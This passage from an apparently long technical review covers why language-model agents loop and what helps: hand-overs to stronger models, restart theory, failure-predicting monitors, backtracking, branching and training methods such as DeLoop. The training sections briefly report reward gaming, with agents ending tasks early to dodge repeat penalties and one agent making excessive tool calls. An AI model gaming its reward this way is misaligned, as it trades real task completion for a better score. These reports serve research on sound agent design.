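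The exact settings seem to matter less, although the tests of them were small. On 60 additional tasks, handing over after one earlier execution or after two gave 53 successes, but handing over after one needed 21% more requests to the language model. Waiting for three gave 47 successes. Hand-overs lasting one, two and three actions gave 52, 53 and 50 successes, respectively.

Handing over also saves fewer requests when the default model is weak. Laya, another decision model, completed none of the MapReader tasks alone and 88% with hand-overs to DeepSeek. But this took 1,763 requests to DeepSeek, slightly more than the 1,740 DeepSeek needed to do all the tasks itself. Some agents also stayed stuck despite repeated help. In ALFWorld, all seven tasks that Jev and DeepSeek failed together ran to the step limit after 8 to 13 hand-overs. LoopRoute always returns control after two actions, even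 if the helper has made no progress.

These experiments don't test what happens when the strongest available model gets stuck. Handing over to an equally capable model might still help, because it could have different habits or start with a fresh context, but LoopRoute's results are not evidence for that.

### Mistakes that come before the loop

A loop detector can't fix irreversible actions. In the cooking game, a single one, such as destroying an ingredient the recipe needs, can lose the game. With hand-overs to DeepSeek, the number of games that ran out of steps fell from 43 to 2, but 11 of the 100 games were still lost after an irreversible action.

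Jev alone had lost only 3 games this way. Replacing its repeated actions with its next choice raised the number to 13, probably because an agent stuck in a harmless loop never gets far enough to ruin the meal. Getting it moving again gives it more chances to do so, with or without a helper.

A stronger helper didn't solve this. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash each won all 100 games when they chose every action, but only 83 when they took over from Jev after a loop. Jev had taken an irreversible action in all 17 games that each helper lost. Yu and colleagues suggest checking such actions before they happen. That check would need a warning sign other than repetition, because an agent can ruin an ingredient on its first attempt.

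## When does it pay to start over?

Starting over is worthwhile when a new attempt, with the remaining budget, is more likely to succeed than the current one. Knowing that the current attempt will fail isn't enough reason to restart, because the new one may fail too. Restarts make some randomised algorithms many times faster, but for coding agents, cold restarts, which keep nothing from the abandoned attempt, have mostly helped little or made results worse. Restarts that keep some of the earlier work have done better.

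### Why restarts can save time

Suppose a program searches by making random choices, and each attempt takes 10 steps with probability 0.2 and 1,000 steps otherwise. Without restarts, the search takes 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1,000 = 802 steps on average. If we restart whenever an attempt hasn't finished after 10 steps, each attempt has a 20% chance of finishing, so the search takes five attempts on average, or 50 steps.

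The cutoff has to be right. With a cutoff of 9 steps the program never finishes, and with one of 20 steps it takes 90 on average. In general, let F(t) be the probability that an attempt finishes within t steps. Restarting every c steps then takes an average of

E(c) = [(1 − F(0)) + (1 − F(1)) + … + (1 − F(c − 1))] / F(c)

The numerator is the average number of steps in one try, and the denominator is the chance that the try finishes. For c = 10, this gives 10 / 0.2 = 50 steps.

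Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman worked out the theory in *Optimal Speedup of Las Vegas Algorithms* (1993). They proved that if you know F, no strategy has a lower average than repeating the best fixed cutoff. If you don't know F, you can use their universal schedule of run lengths:

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

After every two runs of the same length, the universal schedule adds one twice as long. If restarting at the best cutoff takes ℓ steps on average, the universal schedule takes at most on the order of ℓ log ℓ. Without information about F, no other schedule can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

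In the example, the universal schedule averages about 325 steps if its unit is one step, because it spends a lot of time on runs too short to finish. With a unit of 10 steps, it averages about 70. Both are far better than 802.

Some real programs behave like this example. In the late 1990s, Carla Gomes, Bart Selman and colleagues studied programs that solve combinatorial puzzles by trial and error. They found that the same program could solve the same puzzle quickly with one set of random choices and run almost indefinitely with another. The running times had heavy tails, meaning that the probability of needing more than t steps fell only as a power of t, roughly t^(−α). If α is 1 or less, the average running time is infinite. A bad early choice can commit the search to a huge region with no solution, and a restart replaces that choice with a new one.

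### When the chance of success rises or falls

Restarting doesn't save any steps on average if every step has the same chance p of success regardless of what came before. If the program restarts after c steps without success, the average number of steps in one try is [1 − (1 − p)^c] / p, and the chance that the try succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^c. Dividing the first by the second gives the average total number of steps, which is 1/p for every cutoff c. If each step has a 1% chance of success, the program takes 100 steps on average with or without restarts.

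What matters, then, is how the chance of success changes during an attempt. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, express this with the hazard λᵤ, the probability that an attempt succeeds at step u given that it hasn't succeeded before. With r steps left after step t, a cold restart is better when

F(r) > 1 − (1 − λₜ₊₁)(1 − λₜ₊₂)…(1 − λₜ₊ᵣ)

The left side is the new attempt's chance of success and the right side is the current attempt's. A falling hazard favours restarting and a rising one favours continuing. A coding agent usually has to read the code before it can fix anything, so its hazard starts near zero and then rises. If it restarts just after reading the code, it has to read everything again.

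Jain and Vedam tested fixed cutoffs by replaying recorded runs on seven bugs in SymPy, a mathematics library. Each agent had a budget of 30 model calls. For GPT-5.6 Luna, which usually succeeded early, stopping at 16 calls and starting again raised the success rate from 82.9% to 85.1%. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the same cutoff lowered it from 68.6% to 26.3%, because many of its successes came after the 16th call.

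Even Luna's gain came from a single run that was still going at call 16, and the gain didn't reappear on 12 further tasks. The universal schedule did worse than the fixed cutoff. Depending on its unit, it succeeded in 46% to 67% of cases with Luna and in none with DeepSeek, because it never ran an attempt long enough for DeepSeek to finish. The theorem bounds the average time to success when there is no deadline, so this result doesn't contradict it. With a budget of 30 calls, short attempts can use up the calls before a long one begins.

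### Can a monitor pick the runs to abandon?

A restart could still help if a monitor could identify early which attempts were going badly. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 147,002 recorded coding runs from four combinations of model and harness. The runs include repeated attempts at the same tasks, so the researchers could check whether a monitor detected bad attempts or only hard tasks.

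They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen successful run a better score than a randomly chosen failed one. When they compared only attempts at the same task after 20,000 tokens, the AUC was about 0.50, about the same as guessing. This held for a model that counted the agent's actions, one trained only on differences between attempts at the same task, and a small language model that read the run. The agents had already done a good deal of work by that point, as 88% of runs in the main dataset had executed a test and 33% had edited code.

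A weak signal did appear later. In the main dataset, the AUC was 0.54 at 40,000 tokens and 0.56 at 60,000, when only 23% of runs were still going. By then, a new attempt would have had much less budget left.

Srinivasan and colleagues then used recorded runs to simulate a monitor that stopped low-scoring runs at 20,000 tokens. They replaced each stopped run with another recorded attempt at the same task. The two attempts shared one token limit, so with a limit of 75,000, the replacement had 55,000 left. They compared 224 configurations against letting the runs continue, varying the token limit, the share of runs stopped, and whether those runs were chosen by the monitor or at random.

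Continuing was better than restarting in 216 of the 224 comparisons, meaning that it did at least as well on both success and cost and better on at least one. Seven were ties. In the remaining comparison, restarting raised success by less than 0.01 percentage points and cost more. With SWE-agent and Qwen3.5 at a limit of 75,000 tokens, continuing solved 28.7% of tasks, while restarting the lowest-scoring half of runs solved 20.7% and used slightly more tokens.

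The 216 configurations are somewhat weaker evidence than their number suggests. About half had limits of 30,000 or 50,000 tokens, which left a replacement only 10,000 or 30,000. Between 91% and 100% of runs need more than that, so restarting had little chance of doing better. The other 112 configurations are more informative, and continuing was better in 111 of them. However, all the restarts were cold, and the monitors flagged likely failure in general, not loops specifically.

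### How task difficulty flatters a monitor

A monitor can look accurate without being able to tell successful attempts at a task from failed ones. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at an easy task and succeeds in nine, then makes ten at a hard task and succeeds in one. A monitor gives every easy attempt the same high score and every hard attempt the same low score. Of the 100 pairs of a successful and a failed attempt, it ranks 81 correctly and 1 incorrectly, and the other 18 are ties. Counting ties as half, its AUC is 0.90. But within each task its AUC is 0.50, because every attempt gets the same score.

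Srinivasan and colleagues showed that this can happen with real runs. They calculated each task's success rate from half of its attempts and used that rate to score the other half. The AUC across all tasks was 0.97, even though the scores contained no information about individual attempts.

This kind of monitor is nearly useless for deciding whether to restart, because it flags attempts at the hard task, where a new attempt has only a 10% chance of success. A team that wants to avoid spending money on hard tasks could estimate difficulty before the agent begins, which would also save the first 20,000 tokens.

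Such a monitor can beat restarting runs at random because it leaves alone easy runs that are about to succeed. With SWE-agent and Qwen3.5, restarting the runs that the monitor picked solved 1.98 percentage points more tasks than restarting the same number at random. About 1.75 points came from which tasks it picked, and 0.24 from which attempts it picked within a task. But leaving every run alone would have solved eight points more than restarting the monitor's picks, so a developer who compared the monitor only with random restarts would wrongly conclude that it worked.

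### What an accurate monitor is worth

Jain and Vedam calculate the gain from a monitor whose alarms each trigger a cold restart. Suppose that 50 of 100 runs would succeed and 50 would fail, and that the monitor correctly classifies 90% of each group. Each restarted run succeeds with probability q.

- The monitor flags 45 of the failing runs, and their replacements add 45q successes.
- It also flags 5 of the successful runs. This loses 5 successes, and the replacements win back 5q.

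If a replacement run succeeds with probability q, the net gain per 100 runs is 45q + 5q − 5 = 50q − 5 successes. With the same monitor accuracy, that is a loss of 5 successes if replacements never succeed, no change at q = 0.1, and a gain of 35 at q = 0.8.

More generally, if a share s of runs would succeed, the monitor flags a share d of the failing runs, and it flags a share f of the successful ones, the gain per run is

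(1 − s)dq − sf(1 − q)

This is positive when

q > sf / [(1 − s)d + sf]

The right side is the share of flagged runs that would have succeeded without a restart. So restarting is worthwhile if the replacement is more likely to succeed than the average flagged run. In the earlier example of infinite loops at Meta, 47 of 84 flags were wrong. If all 47 of those runs would have succeeded and the other 37 would have failed, the replacements would have to succeed more than 56% of the time.

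The formula assumes that a replacement is equally likely to succeed whichever run it replaces. This is rarely true across tasks, because failures are concentrated on the hard ones. In the extreme case, half the tasks are certain to succeed and half are impossible. A perfect monitor would then flag every failure and no success, but restarting the flagged runs would gain nothing because they would all be on impossible tasks.

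### A better signal at a high price

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, found that restarting can be worthwhile if the harness has access to the current run's chance of success. To measure that chance directly, they re-executed each failed run's recorded commands to rebuild the agent's environment at various points, let the agent continue from each point at least eight times, and counted the successes.

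They did this for 47 failed runs of Qwen3.6-27B on coding tasks, and estimated from separate runs how often a new attempt would succeed in the remaining steps. They restarted at the first point where a new attempt was estimated to be at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed than continuing. Based on recorded data, they estimated that this would raise the success rate on these tasks from 44% to 57%. They then made 240 real restarts at the chosen points, and 39% succeeded, compared with 26% for continuing from the same points.

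These restarts came at step 7 of a possible 100 on average, so the new attempts had nearly the full budget. But early timing alone doesn't explain the gain. Restarting every run at step 10 lowered the expected success rate by 7 points because it also interrupted runs that would have succeeded.

The study gives an idea of what a very good monitor could achieve, but its method isn't practical in ordinary use. Measuring one run took about 331 continuations, and attempting the task a few more times would take far less computation. The 44% and 57% come from the 21 of 150 tasks that the agent solved in two to six of eight attempts, where restarting can help more than on the 77 tasks it always solved or the 28 it never did. The 57% estimate also assumes that the rule never restarts a run that would have succeeded. With the weaker Qwen3.5-9B, the gain was only 5 points.

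Language models were not a usable substitute for these measurements. Shen and colleagues asked four models to read each run and name the first mistake. Restarting at that point lowered the expected success rate by 3 to 8 points. The two newest models named a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs, so restarting whenever they named one would have abandoned many runs that were going well.

### Keeping the code

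A failed attempt may contain useful work. FailFast–RestartSmart, the system that Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, therefore saves an abandoned coding run's edits. It works as follows:

1. A small language model reads the task and the agent's last eight steps, and raises an alarm if it expects the run to fail.
2. The agent continues until it has made its next edit and then taken five steps without another, so that the system doesn't save a half-finished change.
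3. A new attempt starts with the original code, an empty history and a full budget.
4. The new agent gets a tool that shows the old edits and can apply or remove them. They are off at first, and the instructions describe them as unverified.

Wang and colleagues compared this with a cold restart after the same alarms, using Qwen3.6-27B. They allowed the monitor to flag up to about a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded. Without any restarts, the agent solved 66.6% of tasks. Their percentages imply the following counts for the 500 test runs, of which the monitor flagged 194:

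| | Cold restart | Old edits available |
|---|---|---|
| Rescued, of 114 flagged runs that would have failed | 23 | 33 |
| Lost, of 80 flagged runs that would have succeeded | 22 | 7 |
| Final success rate | 66.8% | 71.8% |
| Extra tokens | 18.2% | 43.8% |

The cold restarts barely changed the total number of successes. The 194 original runs would have produced 80, and their replacements produced 81. This is about what we would expect if the monitor mainly recognised hard tasks. The replacements succeeded in 58 of the 80 cases where the original would have succeeded, but only 23 of the 114 where it would have failed.

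A good part of the benefit of saving the edits came from making false alarms less harmful. Saving them rescued 10 more failing runs and prevented the loss of 15 runs that the monitor had flagged by mistake. If the first agent was already close to a correct fix, the second could finish it. When the system saved the edits immediately instead of waiting for the agent to finish them, the share of wrongly flagged runs it lost rose from 8.8% to 18.8%.

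Unlike the comparison in *Continue or Restart?*, this one gives the replacements a full budget, which is probably why cold restarts tied instead of losing. The version with old edits also used more tokens than the cold restarts, and Wang and colleagues did not test whether spending those extra tokens another way would have helped as much.

### Going back part of the way

An agent can backtrack to an earlier state and continue from there instead of starting over, so it keeps the work it did before that point. Go-Explore does this with saved game states.

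When an agent works on a computer, its harness needs a way to restore files and programs. Shen and colleagues saved copies of the environment every few steps and re-executed recorded commands to reach the points in between. Re-execution failed for about a quarter of the runs, where commands printed different values each time. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) proposes support in the operating system instead. Each attempt records its changes in a separate layer over the original files. The system applies those changes to the originals if the attempt succeeds and deletes the layer if it fails. Deleting the layer restores the files but doesn't undo anything the agent has changed outside the computer.

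Deciding how far to go back is the harder problem. In Shen and colleagues' failed runs, the largest drop in the chance of success typically came 28% of the way through, usually while the agent was only reading. In one run, the chance fell from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32 after the agent searched for a file and started looking at the wrong class. Any failing test would have appeared later, so going back to just before it would have left the agent with the same wrong idea.

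A judge doesn't reliably solve this problem either. The four language models used as judges named 162 steps as the first mistake, and 88 of those came after the largest drop in the chance of success. In 30 of the 47 runs, that chance declined gradually, with no single step responsible for most of the loss. An existing rollback method slightly reduced the success rate in preliminary tests by Wang and colleagues, probably because it disrupted runs that were going well.

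### A fresh context with the same files

An agent can also clear its conversation but keep its files. Clearing the conversation removes failed actions that the agent might imitate, but also the record of what it has tried. Notes can preserve that record, but they can also carry over mistakes, as Claude's did in Mt. Moon. Wang and colleagues avoided long summaries because they found that a summary tended to make the new agent follow the old one's reasoning.

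Jain and Vedam tested restarting agents with a fresh context on four hard tasks. When an agent made three invalid tool calls in a row, the harness deleted the conversation and gave a new agent the original task and a short, automatically generated list of changed files. None of 20 runs succeeded, compared with 1 of 20 without the reset, and the average cost rose by 57%. The resets kept runs from ending in invalid tool calls, but the agents then worked until they ran out of budget. The test is too small to rule out a benefit, and the tasks may have been too hard for this agent.

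A larger study, *Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026), tested a different kind of work, open-ended problems such as packing shapes into the smallest rectangle or scheduling jobs on machines. The agents could submit solutions for a score as often as they liked. Clearing the conversation at fixed points while keeping the files raised the average score across 11 tasks from 0.45 to 0.55, where 0 is the worst run on a task and 1 is the best. But it helped on only six of the 11, so a fresh context alone is a fairly unreliable remedy.

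### Branching from the best result

Cai and colleagues mainly wanted to stop agents from refining a mediocre idea for days. On one task, eight runs of the same agent levelled off at scores between 68 and 100, and more computation didn't close the gap. According to a language model's comparison of the submitted programs, each run mostly stayed with one type of solution.

Their method, fork-and-flush, combines fresh contexts with competition between branches:

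1. Start four agents independently, then keep the one with the highest score.
2. When the run has used a third of the budget, make four copies of its files and give each copy to an agent with an empty context.
3. Let each agent use about 6% of the total budget, then continue with the one that has the highest score.
4. Do the same when the run has used two thirds of the budget.

With the same total budget, fork-and-flush averaged 0.78 across 13 tasks, compared with 0.47 for a single uninterrupted run and 0.54 for the best of four independent runs, each with a quarter of the budget. Fork-and-flush had the highest average on every task except a codebreaking one, where single runs solved an average of 155 instances and fork-and-flush solved 145.

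The researchers tested the two parts separately on 11 of the tasks:

| | Same context | Fresh context |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Four branches | 0.57 | 0.71 |

In one packing run, three of the four branches continued with nearly the same solution. The fourth switched to a different approach with its first submission, and the run finished at 93.9, compared with a median of 84.6 for single runs. Telling a branch to choose a different approach did not noticeably help, since the half of the branches that were told to do so won 46% of the rounds.

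Fork-and-flush runs four attempts for a while and compares their actual scores, so it doesn't need to predict which one will succeed. The system also keeps the best solution so far, even if a branch goes badly. This is a big advantage over restarting a coding agent that can tell only at the end whether it has fixed the bug. Without a reliable score partway through, the harness would have to rely on a monitor's guess to choose between branches.

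Cai and colleagues also tried branching only when a run had stopped improving. In 15 of 25 runs, the trigger never fired before the budget ran out because tiny improvements kept resetting it, even when the agent was only polishing a poor solution. A trigger that depends on progress stopping can therefore miss this kind of stagnation. Branching on a fixed schedule avoids the problem.

### Moving on to another task

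When an agent has many tasks, it can stop working on one and try another. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) calls its version Reset-and-Discard. The agent makes one attempt at each task, removes those it has solved, and returns to the rest in the next round. "Reset" here means moving to the next task, not retrying the same one.

Suppose half the tasks in a large pool have a 50% chance of success per attempt and the other half have a 1% chance. An agent that finishes each task before moving on needs an average of 2 attempts for an easy task and 100 for a hard one, which averages to 51 attempts per solved task. An agent that tries each task once and moves on succeeds 25.5% of the time, so it needs about 4 attempts per solved task until it runs out of new tasks.

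Meir and colleagues prove that, with independent attempts at a large pool of tasks of varying difficulty, an agent solves the most tasks for a given budget by trying each task once before moving on. Moving on helps because a task the agent has failed is more likely to be hard. Each task has a constant chance of success per attempt, so how long the agent waits before retrying the same task makes no difference.

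One simulation of Reset-and-Discard used recorded runs of an older coding agent, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, on 266 real software issues. To solve 10% of them, Reset-and-Discard needed 182 attempts on average, compared with 6,448 for retrying each issue until it was solved. Across several targets, it needed 17 to 36 times fewer attempts. The difference is this large partly because the comparison method never gives up on an issue. Most teams would limit attempts per issue, so they would save less by switching.

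This result often matters to a company with a long list of bugs, but not to a user who needs one particular bug fixed. It is consistent with the finding that early monitors mostly detect how difficult a task is. Knowing the difficulty helps in choosing which task to work on next, even when it is of little help in deciding whether to restart the current one.

### Deciding whether to replace a stuck run

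Cold restarts hurt in one study, made no difference in another and helped in a third, mainly because the studies set budgets and chose which runs to restart differently. Srinivasan and colleagues deducted the abandoned work from the replacement's budget and had almost no information about individual attempts. Wang and colleagues gave the replacement a new budget but also had almost no information about individual attempts. Shen and colleagues deducted the abandoned steps too, but they restarted early and had measured the chance of success at each point.

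Restarting also helps only on tasks that the agent sometimes solves and sometimes doesn't, because a new attempt can't change the outcome if every attempt ends the same way. Cai and colleagues illustrated this with logic puzzles of adjustable size. Results varied most between runs when a model did about half as well as a standard solver, and hardly at all when the puzzles were trivial or far too hard.

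None of these studies tested restarts triggered by a loop. A loop should be a better reason to restart than a general prediction of failure, because an agent that keeps getting the same result may have almost no chance of success if it continues. But a single repeat isn't enough, since 52.4% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's looping runs in Chen and colleagues' tests succeeded anyway. Restarting this model after any repeat would help only if the new attempts succeeded more often than that, on tasks that are probably harder than average. For Qwen3-8B, new attempts would only have to succeed more than 15.1% of the time, but that model is also much less likely to succeed on a new attempt.

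A harness could wait for several repeats before restarting, which would give stronger evidence that the run is stuck but leave less budget for a new attempt. If it keeps the old work available, as FailFast–RestartSmart does, a mistaken restart does less harm. If it can measure the quality of a partial result, it can also run the original and a new attempt side by side for a short time and keep whichever does better. The remaining unknown is the new attempt's chance of success, which a team could estimate by restarting a random half of the looping runs and comparing the two halves at the same total budget.

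## Can training remove the habit of looping?

Training can remove most loops, but an agent that loops less doesn't necessarily finish more tasks. In the most detailed study, an 8-billion-parameter model learned to loop far less and took a third as many steps, but its success rate barely changed. Much of the reduction came from answering sooner. Training on recoveries from mistakes has improved success rates more, although it usually needs a stronger model to supply the examples.

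### Learning from its own loops

Chen and colleagues developed a training method, DeLoop, that takes its examples from the agent's own runs:

1. Run the agent on training tasks and flag every repeat (same call, same result).
2. Treat the repeat as the worse choice.
3. Look further along the same run for the first different call that isn't a repeat, and treat it as the better choice. If there is none, discard the example.
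4. Pair both choices with the history just before the repeat.
5. Train the model to prefer the better choice, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method for learning from pairs of responses.

In the server-counting task, the worse choice is to search again from row 3, column 0, and the better choice is the agent's own later call, which marks the server there as visited.

For each pair, DPO minimises this loss:

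L = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] )

Here x is the history, y⁺ is the better choice and y⁻ is the repeat. π is the probability that the model in training assigns to a choice, and π₀ is the probability that the original model assigned to it. The first logarithm measures how much training has raised the probability of the better choice, and the second does the same for the repeat. β, set to 0.05, scales the difference between them, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. Before training, both ratios are 1, so σ is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. The loss falls as the first logarithm increases relative to the second.

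Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two choices, it can fall even when both become less likely, as happened here. The average log-probability of the better choice fell from −44.0 to −51.1, while that of the repeat fell much further, from −40.6 to −132.6, so DeLoop mostly taught the model what to avoid. The better choices still mattered. When Chen and colleagues replaced them with random earlier actions from the same history, 41.9% of runs looped, compared with 5.7% for the real pairs.

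DeLoop doesn't require information about whether a run succeeded, and 82.6% of its 8,000 training pairs came from failed runs. It also doesn't check whether the choice it treats as better is good, and in one pair that choice was to end the task with the answer 1.

### Fewer loops and shorter runs

Chen and colleagues compared DeLoop with other remedies on 300 new CodeGym tasks, using Qwen3-8B with context compression:

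| Method | Looping runs (%) | Success (%) | Steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 57.3 | 25.1 | 15.0 |
| Reflection when stuck | 55.3 | 24.3 | 14.6 |
| Duplicate blocker | 46.7 | 25.3 | 14.7 |
| Imitating successful runs | 42.7 | 21.3 | 10.6 |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty per repeat | 15.0 | 24.7 | 6.4 |
| DeLoop | 6.1 | 25.9 | 4.7 |

The blocker's 46.7% includes the repeats it refused to execute, unlike the 5.7% given earlier. The agent still had to write each of them, so it used about 24,900 tokens per task, compared with 12,700 for DeLoop.

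Success rose more in some other models:

| Model | Looping runs (%) | Success (%) | Steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7 → 2.0 | 17.8 → 19.4 | 17.5 → 5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3 → 6.1 | 25.1 → 25.9 | 15.0 → 4.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5 → 12.9 | 37.7 → 44.8 | 13.5 → 8.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9 → 12.3 | 45.1 → 52.3 | 15.3 → 8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.7 → 26.0 | 49.7 → 55.3 | 19.2 → 15.0 |

The models that already solved more tasks gained the most, which fits the idea that breaking a loop helps mainly when the agent has a better approach available. But the training also differed, since Qwen3-14B learned from 2,331 pairs of its own and Qwen3-8B from 8,000. When Chen and colleagues trained the 14B model on the 8B model's 8,000 pairs instead, its loop rate fell further, to 9.3%, but its success rate was 44.3%, no better than without training. The 8B model, trained on the 14B model's pairs,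 looped in 35.0% of runs and solved 28.7% of tasks. The source and number of pairs may therefore matter as much as model size.

### Better choices or earlier stopping?

DeLoop could reduce loops simply by making the agent stop early. With a learning rate nearly four times as high, it cut loops to 0.7% of runs, but the agent took only 1.6 steps on average and its success rate fell to 19.3%.

To see what the normally trained model did instead of looping, Chen and colleagues stopped recorded runs at 250 points just before a repeat and had each model choose the next action. DeLoop cut the share of repeats from 15.6% to 6.0%, but at these points it mainly taught the agent to end the task. The share of choices that did so rose from 3.6% to 24.0%, while the share that matched the recorded way out of the loop stayed about the same, at 20.8% before training and 19.2% after.

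Stopping early was often reasonable. On 164 of the 300 tasks, the trained agent answered within four steps on average. It solved 30.1% of its runs on these tasks in an average of 2.7 steps, while the untrained agent solved the same share in an average of 13.0. The untrained agent's ten extra steps did not raise its overall success rate, although the margin of error was about six percentage points either way.

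Chen and colleagues also prove that caution alone can nearly eliminate an agent's loops only if the agent acts less. Suppose that after compression, each action has at least a 10% chance of being a repeat because the summary leaves out what the agent has tried. To average no more than half a repeat per task, the agent can average at most five such actions per task (0.5 / 0.1). To do more work without looping more, it has to get better at recognising repeats.

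Training reduced the agent's looping, and shorter runs can't explain the whole reduction. Between the sixth and tenth steps, 4.1% of the trained agent's actions were repeats, compared with 22.3% without training. Among runs of 11 to 20 steps, the loop rate fell from 69.1% to 29.2%. The agent also became more selective about which calls it repeated. Repeated calls that returned nothing new fell from 24.9% to 2.5% of steps, while those that returned something new fell less sharply, from 10.6% to 5.8%, though this still meant losing nearly half of its useful checks per step.

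For Qwen3-8B, DeLoop works well for saving computation. It improves the agent's choices somewhat, but there is little evidence that it helps the agent solve tasks where it used to get stuck.

### Does the new habit carry over?

A second version, DeLoop-Mix, adds 4,635 pairs from household tasks and from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of work in a computer terminal. Training on DeLoop-Mix raised Qwen3-8B's success rate on CodeGym to 30.3%, with loops in 10.1% of runs. The gain in success may have little to do with loops, however, because training on the added pairs alone raised success to 31.3% but left the loop rate at 55.3%.

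In environments that contributed no training pairs, DeLoop-Mix reduced loops without improving success:

- In AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, loops fell from 73.7% to 40.9% of runs and success from 7.0% to 5.8%.
- In ScienceWorld, loops fell from 96.5% to 83.5% and success from 3.5% to 1.5%.
- In BrowseComp-Plus, a web-research benchmark, loops fell from 22.4% to 1.2%, while accuracy stayed the same.

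The larger Qwen3-32B did better. After training only on CodeGym, it still looped in 54.5% of ALFWorld runs, but this was down from 64.9%, and its success rate rose from 33.6% to 42.5%. Some of what it learned evidently carried over to ALFWorld's household tasks.

### Penalties and how they go wrong

Reinforcement learning can penalise repeats directly. Chen and colleagues gave no reward for solving the task, so the agent could avoid every penalty by finishing early. At the 250 loop points, it ended the task 26.0% of the time, slightly more often than with DeLoop.

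Dupty and colleagues kept the reward for success and added a small penalty for repeated observations. After 100 training steps, their small model completed 52.3% of ALFWorld tasks in unseen rooms, compared with 34.4% for an identical model trained without the penalty. In familiar rooms, the rates were 57.8% and 39.1%. Runs in unseen rooms also got shorter, from 40.5 to 32.7 steps. The agent wasn't just quitting sooner, because it completed more tasks. This is good evidence that a penalty can raise the success rate as well as shorten runs, although there was only one training run per setting.

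Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-PO*, combine success and efficiency differently. They first estimate how many tool calls each training task needs. A correct run then scores between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on how its calls compare with that estimate, and each repeated call counts twice. Failed runs can earn partial credit for finding relevant evidence, but always less than 0.5, so the agent can't score higher by giving up to save calls.

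On GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, the 27B model's success rate rose from 51.3% to 57.4% in its low-effort mode, while its calls fell from 10.7 to 5.2 per question. The 9B model also made fewer calls on four sets of simpler search questions that the researchers had kept out of training, but its accuracy fell on all four, from 75.8% to 63.2% on one of them. The model had fewer unnecessary calls to cut on these questions, so it probably cut some that it needed.

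A poorly designed reward can make an agent call tools far too rarely or far too often. When Ye and colleagues tested an earlier efficiency reward for comparison, the 27B model ended up making only 0.01 tool calls per run. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) describes the opposite failure in an agent that answers chemistry questions. Its training rewarded required calls but did not penalize extra ones. The agent made 18.33 calls per question when 3.15 were needed, about half of them to tools it had already used, and 97% of the time it ran out of budget without answering. Adding a reward term for precision, the share of calls that were needed, fixed the problem.

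### Why rewarding success may not teach recovery

An agent trained only on success can learn to leave a failed approach, provided it sometimes does so already. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied this with small models in a puzzle world. A key normally opens a chest 80% of the time, but 5% of chests have changed and need a hammer. After k failures, the probability that the chest has changed is

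0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2ᵏ)

The probability is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. Switching tools is worthwhile once the probability passes about 44%, so the agent should try the key twice and then use the hammer. Reinforcement learning moved the models towards this policy. They switched less often after one failure, 10% of the time instead of 22%, and more often after two, 77% instead of 56%.

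But when the original model made the right switch in at most 1 in 232 decisions, none of 90 training runs learned it. The switch became even rarer, because the reward kept reinforcing the key. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that the number of groups of attempts in which at least one attempt switched and won predicted success. With about 35 such groups, a run had an even chance of learning the switch. If each attempt has a chance p of switching and winning, a group of N attempts contains at least one such win with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With p = 0.1% and groups of 16, a run would need about 2,200 groups to expect 35 with a win. With four to eight times the original training budget, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that none had learned before.

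Language-model agents can evidently learn some recovery from ordinary reinforcement learning. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports a test of a model before and after such training, using the same 191 histories containing failed tool calls. The trained version corrected the call on its next action in 41.4% of cases, compared with 27.2% for the original. An agent can probably discover a fix for an unsupported tool argument by chance much more easily than a new approach to the whole task.

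### Training on recoveries

Researchers can also add recoveries to the training instead of waiting for the agent to find them. He, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *PivotOPD*, first checked whether failed ALFWorld runs were still recoverable. They found 72 where Qwen3-8B made a mistake that moved it further from the goal. When they replayed the runs from the first such mistake, the model succeeded 8% of the time. Correcting the mistake raised this to 59%. Keeping the mistake but forcing the right action on the next two turns worked almost as well, at 58%.

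He and colleagues then had a larger model identify likely mistakes in the agent's training runs and suggest better actions for the turn with each mistake and the next few turns. They trained the agent to choose these actions without the hints. In replays of the 72 mistakes, the trained agent recovered 72.7% of the time. The rate was 45.8% when the agent was trained only to prevent the mistakes, and 20.3% with a standard method of learning from hints.

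The effect on ordinary tasks was smaller. With the 8B model, the full method completed 93.0% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 90.8% for the best alternative. With a 1.7B model, it completed 73.7%, only 1.2 points more than training for prevention alone. An agent that makes fewer mistakes needs to recover less often. The full method also raised another model's success rate on real software issues by 3.2 points, while the standard method raised it by 0.2 points.

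In *ReTerm*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) train agents to continue from their own failed attempts at terminal tasks. They save the state of the computer when Qwen3.5-9B fails, then have a stronger model finish the task. They tell the stronger model only that the attempt failed, so it has to work out why. They keep about 10,000 successful recoveries, discarding any that contain pointless loops, and train the agent on part of this set. They then use reinforcement learning on a mixture of fresh tasks and new failures, with 16 attempts to recover from each failure.

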